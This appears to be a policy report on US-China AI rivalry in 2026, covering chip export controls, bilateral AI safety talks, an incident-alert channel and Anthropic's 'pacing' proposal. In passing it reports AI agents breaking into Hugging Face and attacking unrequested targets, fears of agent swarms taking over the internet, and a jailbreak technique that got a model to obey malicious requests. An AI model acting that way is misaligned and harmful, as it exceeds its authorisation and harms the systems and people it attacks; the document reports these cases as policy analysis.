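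The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS now says that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023. That will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice that the regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes.

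The restrictions do not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips there. When BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed that rule's control on model weights. A trained model can be far more useful to a rival than the chips that produced it, but the new rule leaves companies to protect their own weights.

### Military use, or as large a lead as possible?

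In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was restricting technologies China could use to "modernize its military capabilities". Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said the same year that such measures were not meant to stifle China's economic modernisation.

The rules are much broader than that purpose suggests. They cover any company headquartered in China, so a firm that wants chips to recommend videos faces the same limits as one that designs missiles. But a broad rule could be an honest security measure if no narrower one would keep the chips from the Chinese army. Computing power is easy to redirect, and an army laboratory could rent it from the video company. China also has an official policy of "military-civil fusion", which channels commercial technology to the armed forces.

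Other US statements describe aims beyond limiting China's army. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said of technologies such as advanced chips that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary of the December 2024 rules by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes their aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its development of its own semiconductor industry. BIS justified the H200 rule by citing the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

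Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, repeated Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead and applied it to science and manufacturing as well as AI. He was speaking for a company by then, so his testimony is weaker evidence of government policy than Sullivan's speech.

The cap on H200 sales to China limits China's gains relative to the United States and has little to do with any particular weapon. Officials set the cap at half of American sales, so China can buy more whenever American customers do. If they feared what China's army could do with a certain amount of computing power, they would presumably have set a fixed number of chips. BIS says the conditions should stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

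### China's complaint and its countermeasures

The day after the November rule appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Washington had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. He called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry made the same complaint about national security and threatened countermeasures. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, spoke of "technological containment" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, but neither ministry used the word "containment" in these remarks.

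The word "overstretched" implies that a country may restrict some trade for its security. Chinese officials could hardly deny this, since China imposes such restrictions too. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply of rare earths.

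In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to firms they owned. Ten days later China took its boldest step, announcing that even foreign companies outside China would need its permission to export some products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. This was the kind of long-arm jurisdiction that Beijing condemns. It worked, in that Washington suspended its rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) under a truce that Trump and Xi agreed at the end of October. China also suspended its new rule. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027.

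Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits the charge of containment less well. If Beijing had thought chips were its only problem, it would have let in 600,000 H200s. Chinese officials want companies to use domestic processors where they can, especially for running finished models, because Washington could cut off American supplies at any time, as the H20 had already shown it might. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia had come back too late to regain the market from Chinese chipmakers.

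### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China is short of the best chips, but American rules are only part of the reason. In October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Washington legalised H200 sales to China during that year, so Beijing's import limits and rising demand must explain much of the increase. The price of newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, is better evidence of the American rules' effect, because the United States still bans their sale to China. A server with those chips cost over 20 million yuan. When the November rule threatened rented computing as well, Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

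Chhabra estimated at the end of 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that output was probably about a hundred times as large. Taken literally, these estimates put American designers ahead by a factor of 400 in new computing power. The gap between the leading labs is far smaller, about 16 to one on the estimate ChinaTalk cites. The two figures measure different things, but they probably differ mainly because Chinese labs use many American chips, including ones bought before the bans, weaker legal versions, and ones rented abroad.

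Some Chinese developers also use smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators at a hearing on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Indian Express also mentions a recent study of leading Chinese open-weight models, which found numerical patterns in their weights that suggest training on banned Blackwell chips.

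The effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to see, since they are still only about six to nine months behind. One might expect a sixteenfold shortage of computing power to put them further behind. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell fourfold each year, to use an invented figure, a lab with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power would be two years behind. For the lag to be only eight months, the requirement would have to fall 64-fold each year.

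Something else must therefore be helping Chinese labs keep up. They can read published research, train on the outputs of American models, and skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere. American labs also use much of their computing power to serve customers. The small gap does not prove that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up or even gone ahead. Chhabra rightly says that the important comparison is with what would have happened without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

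Huang has long argued that the controls backfire by making Chinese chipmakers stronger. If Nvidia could sell freely, he says, China would depend on American technology. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) explains that Amodei takes the opposite view of how sales affect China's chip industry. The H200 episode weakens Huang's case, because Beijing limited imports to avoid that dependence. It would probably have backed its own chipmakers whatever Washington did. But American bans have made it easier to persuade Chinese companies to accept worse chips, so Huang may be partly right about the controls' past effects.

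### Can tight controls and safety talks go together?

Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the National Security Council, proposes banning all AI chip sales to China, including weaker chips, and closing off access through cloud computing. In a Financial Times article summarised by Defence Matters, he argues that this would extend the American lead from seven months to 18 or more. Banks, hospitals and power companies could use the extra time to fix their software before China had AI models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. McGuire would negotiate limits on AI with Beijing at the same time. He compares this with the Cold War, when the United States kept nuclear technology from the Soviet Union but later engaged with it on safeguards against unauthorised launch.

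The opposing argument is that such controls destroy the trust that safety talks need. It is hard to convince Chinese officials that a proposal benefits everyone while trying to double or triple China's lag. Chinese delegates raised the chip restrictions at the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, and China's commerce ministry said the November rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

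So far the controls have not ended the talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect, and earlier meetings in 2026 had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. But the chip dispute remained unresolved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who suggested that both governments may prefer easier subjects, such as farm trade, which could also build trust.

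McGuire's precedent only partly supports his argument. American trade bans did no harm in the case of the coded lock, which required no trust, but they made Reagan's promise of a missile shield harder to believe. By the same logic, tight chip controls should be compatible with warnings about accidents or an exchange of published tests. They would be a bigger obstacle to a deal in which China relied on an AI system that Americans could switch off. They would also make a mutual slowdown harder for Beijing to accept, because China would be agreeing to it when it was furthest behind.

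### Which parts are containment

Bans on sales to military users target a specific danger and are not containment. The limits on AI chips are harder to classify, because they have a real military purpose but also serve to keep China behind in AI generally. They pass few of the tests that would distinguish a safety measure from containment. Officials have not said what level of Chinese capability or American safety would lead them to lift the limits, and American companies face no similar limit on their computing power. McGuire at least gives a length of time, "18 months or more", and a use for it, although "or more" leaves the end open.

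The controls on chipmaking equipment come closest to containment. According to Squire Patton Boggs, their purpose includes impairing a whole Chinese industry, and many other industries depend on advanced chips. But the restrictions cover far less than China's whole economy. China can make and export older kinds of chip, and three of its internet companies recently ordered more than 3 million legal Nvidia graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Calling the restrictions "containment of China" would therefore be an exaggeration, though they could fairly be called containment of its advanced chip and AI industries.

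The November rule mostly enforces the older limits, so it has the same purpose. It leaves a gap that lets Chinese customers rent chips in US data centres. If officials left that gap deliberately, it is slight evidence against the charge of containment. An American company can monitor what a Chinese customer does with rented chips and cut off access, which is impossible once the chips are in Beijing.

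This makes the H200 sales look odd. They are a substantial transfer, since 10,000 H200s could do GPT-5's estimated training computation in about six months, and the Commerce Department approved more than 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, The New York Times found that the department had also cleared dozens of companies with questionable ties, including one whose registered office was empty. If the controls were meant to prevent military use, the department should have refused these companies.

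The sales also weaken China's charge of containment, since a government determined to hold China back would not have offered it the chips. Kessler defended them as good for "the American technology ecosystem", and they followed trade negotiations with Beijing. Under Trump the controls have been partly a security measure, partly an attempt to stay ahead and partly something to trade. The last of these may be the most awkward for safety talks, because Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether an American warning about a dangerous technology will still apply after the next trade deal.

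## US-China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Chinese officials were suspicious of American safety proposals well before Trump made chips part of his trade negotiations. Their suspicion helped derail the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and it persists. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to alert each other to AI incidents, but had not publicly explained how the alerts would work.

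### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi approved the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco in late 2023. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the talks were about military AI and blame the mismatch between the delegations for turning the discussion towards politics and trade. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese officials wanted to get export controls lifted.

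Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

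Sullivan's 2022 speech about keeping the largest possible lead had given the Chinese some grounds for suspecting containment. A Chinese diplomat who had read it would naturally wonder why Sullivan's staff now wanted to discuss restraint. But none of these accounts of the Geneva meeting mentions an American demand that China slow down or hold back a model. The charge of containment fits the chip controls much better than it fits the American agenda in Geneva.

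The Chinese delegates may also have been unconvinced of the danger. Sullivan thought they were less preoccupied than Americans with building AI that can match people at any intellectual task, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts they were so unaware. He points out that Chinese researchers follow American AI closely and that some have complained openly about their shortage of computing power. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger should make Chinese officials more willing to talk, but if their indifference was a bargaining position, such evidence might have little effect. Later developments give Sullivan's view some support. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to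 his company's.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement is narrower than that. A military could use AI to interpret radar signals and recommend a response and still comply, as long as a human gave the final order. The statement therefore does little to stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false alarm, which an AI system might have raised.

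MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither president made his promise conditional on the other's. Each thought human control was a good idea anyway, so their officials had to negotiate only when and where to say so. The two sides exchanged nothing that could help either build a weapon, and neither gained a way to check on the other. The statement was therefore easy to agree on, but probably changed little in either country's forces.

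Sullivan considered it a first success on AI and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he says they were not particularly interested.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Trump administration became interested in AI talks with China in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks had almost no support among American policymakers, because they saw AI as a race whose winner would dominate. But when Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI.

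The two governments described this agreement differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. An American columnist who met advisers to the Chinese Communist Party in Beijing got a less diplomatic response. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist mentioned that Washington and Moscow had built up their nuclear coordination over more than a decade, and was told that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

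Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious of the talks. They thought Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI. The United States did tighten its controls in November, but that does not prove the commentators were right about its motive for the talks.

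On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent's announcement that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which confirms that the two teams discussed the subject but does not mention the American proposal.

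Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using that mechanism gave the AI talks to the same officials who negotiate tariffs. Trade was already the main subject in New York, whereas in Geneva the Chinese delegates had to change the subject to discuss it.

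The September summit in Washington produced the only text on AI that both governments have published in nearly the same words. They established a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", throughout. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's list of results, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI". According to that list, the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

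The presidents seemed to have agreed on little more than this. Before the meeting, Trump wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump's Treasury was by then proposing a new safety mechanism, so his government did want some change.

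In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September text mentions only views on risks and benefits, so China has not yet published a commitment to exchange testing practices. The two sides do not appear to have done so when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng reports that the meeting lasted an hour and also covered Iran and farm trade.

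The day after that meeting, Bessent announced a different result. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention the armed forces.

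Bessent's two phrases also describe different commitments. An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break a rule that humans must take part in "any" military decision, but would probably be allowed if the rule covered only major actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Until they do, each can reasonably claim that its forces already comply.

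Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They may have to put off discussing AI to deal with trade, which is urgent because their tariff truce expires on 10 January. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans in late November for a new 20 per cent tariff on China.

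### What would happen after an alert?

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement, but they have published almost nothing about it. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent still spoke only of "serious incidents".

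The September text leaves much unsettled about how the two governments would handle an AI incident. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese platform, OpenAI might notice before the American government did, but nothing in the text requires a company to report it. Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether the break-in threatened national security or was an ordinary crime. If they called Beijing, the person who answered would need to understand what an AI agent is and have the authority to wake a senior official. China might then ask OpenAI to shut the agents down, or demand the records of what they had done. The governments have not said whether either request would oblige the other side to act.

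Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggests an alert system with named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports his view that the system would not need strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. A country could send a warning without that trust, but the country receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it. If a Chinese power grid failed and Washington called to say that an American model had caused the failure by accident, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the United States had attacked deliberately and was lying about it. Detailed records from the model would be the best evidence of an accident, but they might also reveal how the model works. Reagan's officials faced a more severe version of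 this problem when they considered letting Soviet inspectors check a shared missile shield.

The two countries also have a poor record with hotlines. Lim and Kok write that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. There is already a hotline between the capitals and a telephone link between the defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for a new line, argues that the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A dedicated AI line with engineers at both ends would help with expertise, but not much if Chinese officials refused to answer until their leaders had decided what to say.

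The channel could still be worth having, because it costs very little and a timely warning might prevent a war. But if the two governments never agree on what counts as an incident, officials will have to decide during the first emergency, when they have the least time.

### What would cross the border

The published agreements provide for warnings and an exchange of views. If Bessent's prediction is right, the two sides will also exchange testing methods. The amount of technology transferred would depend on how much detail they share.

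| What one side tells the other | What the receiver gains | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| One of its military drones has malfunctioned | A reason not to treat the drone as an attack | No |
| Criminals have stolen the weights of a frontier model | Time to prepare, and news that a copy is loose | Not directly, but it could lead to one |
| How it organises people to look for a model's weaknesses | Better tests, and perhaps slightly better models | A small one |
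| Which prompts make a model disclose sensitive data | A way to attack the giver's own models | Yes |
| What specialist biology it feeds into a model | Knowledge that could help to make a weapon | Yes |

The drone case comes from an article in Lawfare about a hypothetical American autonomous system that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. Warning China about it would be embarrassing but would give China no new capability. The stolen weights are a harder case. China would want to know that criminals had a dangerous model, because the criminals might use it against Chinese banks. But Chinese intelligence officers would also learn that a copy existed outside the American data centre, and might look for it. An American official would have to weigh that risk against the harm of leaving China unprepared.

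Singer wants the two sides to discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that test a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, but he would not let either side share the prompts or the biological details. That limit seems sensible, and the general practices Bessent described seem to fall within it. Sharing them would help Chinese labs a little, mostly by saving them time on organisation.

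Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, offers a rough rule in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Sheehan's figures are only illustrative, but if 5 per cent on Epoch AI's index is worth about seven months of progress, 2 per cent might be worth around three. If American labs already use the technique and only Chinese labs gain, sharing it could close a large part of the American lead. Sharing might still be worthwhile if it prevented a bad enough accident. If the gain in capability is too large, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead.

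### Should safety talks include chips?

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would help by spreading good methods and by letting each side see how seriously the other takes a risk. Sheehan expects the Americans to notice, over several meetings, whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a problem, even though he does not expect them to believe Chinese promises. Without such contact, leaders in both countries may assume the other side is ignoring safety altogether, and race harder.

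He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety measures for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and would also keep access to American models off the agenda. They would welcome discussion of how to make open-weight models more secure, but they say the United States should not use safety talks to stop Chinese companies from publishing their models, because Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

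The case against trading chips for safety is partly about verification. If China promised to test its models more thoroughly in return for 100,000 advanced chips, the United States would struggle to tell whether Chinese labs were testing seriously or just producing paperwork, and it could not take the chips back. Rewarding safety work with chips would also give Chinese officials a reason to hold back work they would otherwise have done in their own interest. And because the chip dispute may last for decades, an alert channel that depended on settling it might never open.

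Chinese officials have repeatedly treated chips as part of the AI talks. They raised chip controls in Geneva and placed the new dialogue under the trade talks, and Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests in September. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more cooperation on AI and in the same remarks opposed the tendency to turn technology into a matter of security and politics, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. Xi had said at the White House that in AI the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and not guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

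Raising chip controls in safety talks is more than an attempt to get chips, because the controls and safety limits both affect how fast Chinese AI can advance. If American officials refuse to discuss chips, they are asking China to consider limits on both countries while ignoring the one that Washington already imposes on China. American officials also connect the two issues. When Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, he added that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the lead is a safety measure, then so are the chip controls that protect it, and China can fairly ask to discuss them in a safety dialogue. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, concluded in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage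 the risks jointly and keep its advantage.

Sheehan has the better argument about what the two governments have agreed so far. A country that warns its rival about a runaway system protects itself from a dangerous misunderstanding, so it should not need concessions in return. The same is largely true of general advice on testing. But the Chinese argument is stronger for any agreement to limit how capable models may become. Such a limit could fix China in second place, and how long it stayed there would depend partly on chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who favours a complete ban on chip sales, wants the dialogue to lead to some constraints on China's AI development but would keep export controls out of the talks, a combination Beijing has little reason to accept.

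The two governments have partly separated AI safety from trade. They agreed on the alert channel in September while the chip dispute was unresolved, and Xi still called for closer communication on AI risks three days after Washington announced its November rule. But the trade truce was in force throughout, and Beijing may have cooperated on AI partly to protect it. If the truce lapses on 10 January and officials keep setting up the channel during a tariff fight, that will be much better evidence that safety can be kept separate from trade.

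## A proposal to slow AI down, and why Beijing called it containment

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi's visit to the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that American companies should accept limits and that Washington should seek an agreement with China while keeping it short of chips. Within two days Amodei had annoyed both Trump, who thought a slowdown would help China, and Chinese officials, who thought he was trying to hold China back.

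### What Amodei proposed

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wants to start now partly because AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He believes an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

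The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, evaluators from groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to host evaluators whatever its competitors did, and to give them desks, badges and laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

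*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the agreements Amodei has in mind for the third step. The easiest would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for acute risks, set up a global standards body, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat.

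Until there is an agreement, Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to stop China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to make it harder for Chinese companies to use foreign data centres remotely. Washington restricted such remote access two months later. Amodei expects these measures, along with better protection of model weights, to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

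Anthropic had earlier discussed a different arrangement, which an analysis from Fudan University describes as a collective pause in which leading labs in several countries would stop together under effective verification. China would have had to take part from the start. In the September plan, American companies start without China, and the chip restrictions are meant to stop China from overtaking them.

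### Why Anthropic wants a bigger lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the fullest argument for this combination. It says that when two countries' labs are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A secure lead would ease that pressure and give the United States leverage to make China cooperate on AI governance. Anthropic thinks the prospects for safety talks are best when the American advantage is large. If Washington stops smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and prevents Chinese labs from copying American models, the company says, it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

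Amodei cannot easily drop the chip restrictions from his plan because he wants an extra year or two for safety work, and the American lead is now only about six to nine months. If American labs took a full year for that work while Chinese labs carried on at their present speed, China would be ahead before they finished.

Anthropic also has a safety reason for not wanting China in front. It cites a finding by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse, but it doesn't establish that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard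 asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

Another difficulty is that the United States loses bargaining power as it uses up its lead on safety work. Suppose it is 18 months ahead and its labs use 12 of those months for safety work. China is then six months behind, the race is close again, and much of the bargaining power is gone. The United States can have both the time and the leverage only if the restrictions keep slowing China down while American labs slow themselves.

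A large lead may not make China want to negotiate either. Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow. The history of those talks is awkward for his argument. In 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze. The Soviet Union turned it down, having little reason to accept a freeze while it was behind. By the time SALT opened in 1969, the Soviets had roughly caught up in land-based missiles.

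Anthropic's best evidence for the opposing view is the reaction to its Mythos model. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while its rival had set up a Gatling gun, and within weeks the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI. But Mythos had also alarmed Washington, so fear there may have done as much as American leverage to bring about the talks.

### Who said what in Beijing

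The foreign ministry gave the mildest reply. Asked about the essay on 14 September, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. In the remarks quoted in the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he did not object to slowing down or use the word "containment".

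The commerce ministry, which deals with the chip dispute, was harsher. In remarks carried by the Global Times, it called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had rejected the slowdown, but the chip restrictions were largely White House policy, and a trade official would naturally notice those first.

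Chen Yixin, a top security official, also published an essay that weekend. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. Chen was probably not replying to Amodei. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) dates his essay to the same Saturday, and the later version of the story dates it to Sunday. Either date would have left him very little time to write a response.

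The accusation of containment came from the Global Times, in an editorial on 13 September that also called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper belongs to the state, but its editorials are not government statements. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, nonetheless attributes the "playbook" phrase to Xi himself.

After Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, China Daily, another state newspaper, described this as a coordinated attempt to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* shows that China Daily also supported cooperation between the two countries on risks that neither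 could manage alone.

Chinese officials share some of Amodei's worry. The country's standards agency and its internet regulator say that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, a concern that Xi also raised at the White House. The ministries' objection was to the American pursuit of dominance and the hostility towards China. They have not said whether they would accept slower development under rules that left China free to catch up. Their support for human control doesn't show that they would, because endorsing it in general commits a government to very little.

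Some Chinese researchers are more hostile than the ministries. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that online comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu also admits he feels trapped in the race because other companies would carry on if he stopped, and Amodei says much the same about China.

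### Trump, Sacks and the problem of checking

Trump first responded on 13 September, saying that the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump was attacking the plan's slowdown, which would help China catch up if only American labs slowed down, while the Global Times was attacking its tighter chip restrictions, which would make catching up harder.

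David Sacks, the Trump adviser, made the more precise objection that nobody could verify China's compliance. An inspector checking a promise to limit recursive self-improvement would need to know how many chips a lab was using for research and what its AI agents were doing on them, and might need to read the training code. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this at Anthropic. A Chinese lab is unlikely to give METR's staff the same access, and Anthropic would hardly give it to an evaluator chosen by Beijing, who would learn its training methods. Verification would then itself be a technology transfer, a problem Reagan's missile shield had also posed.

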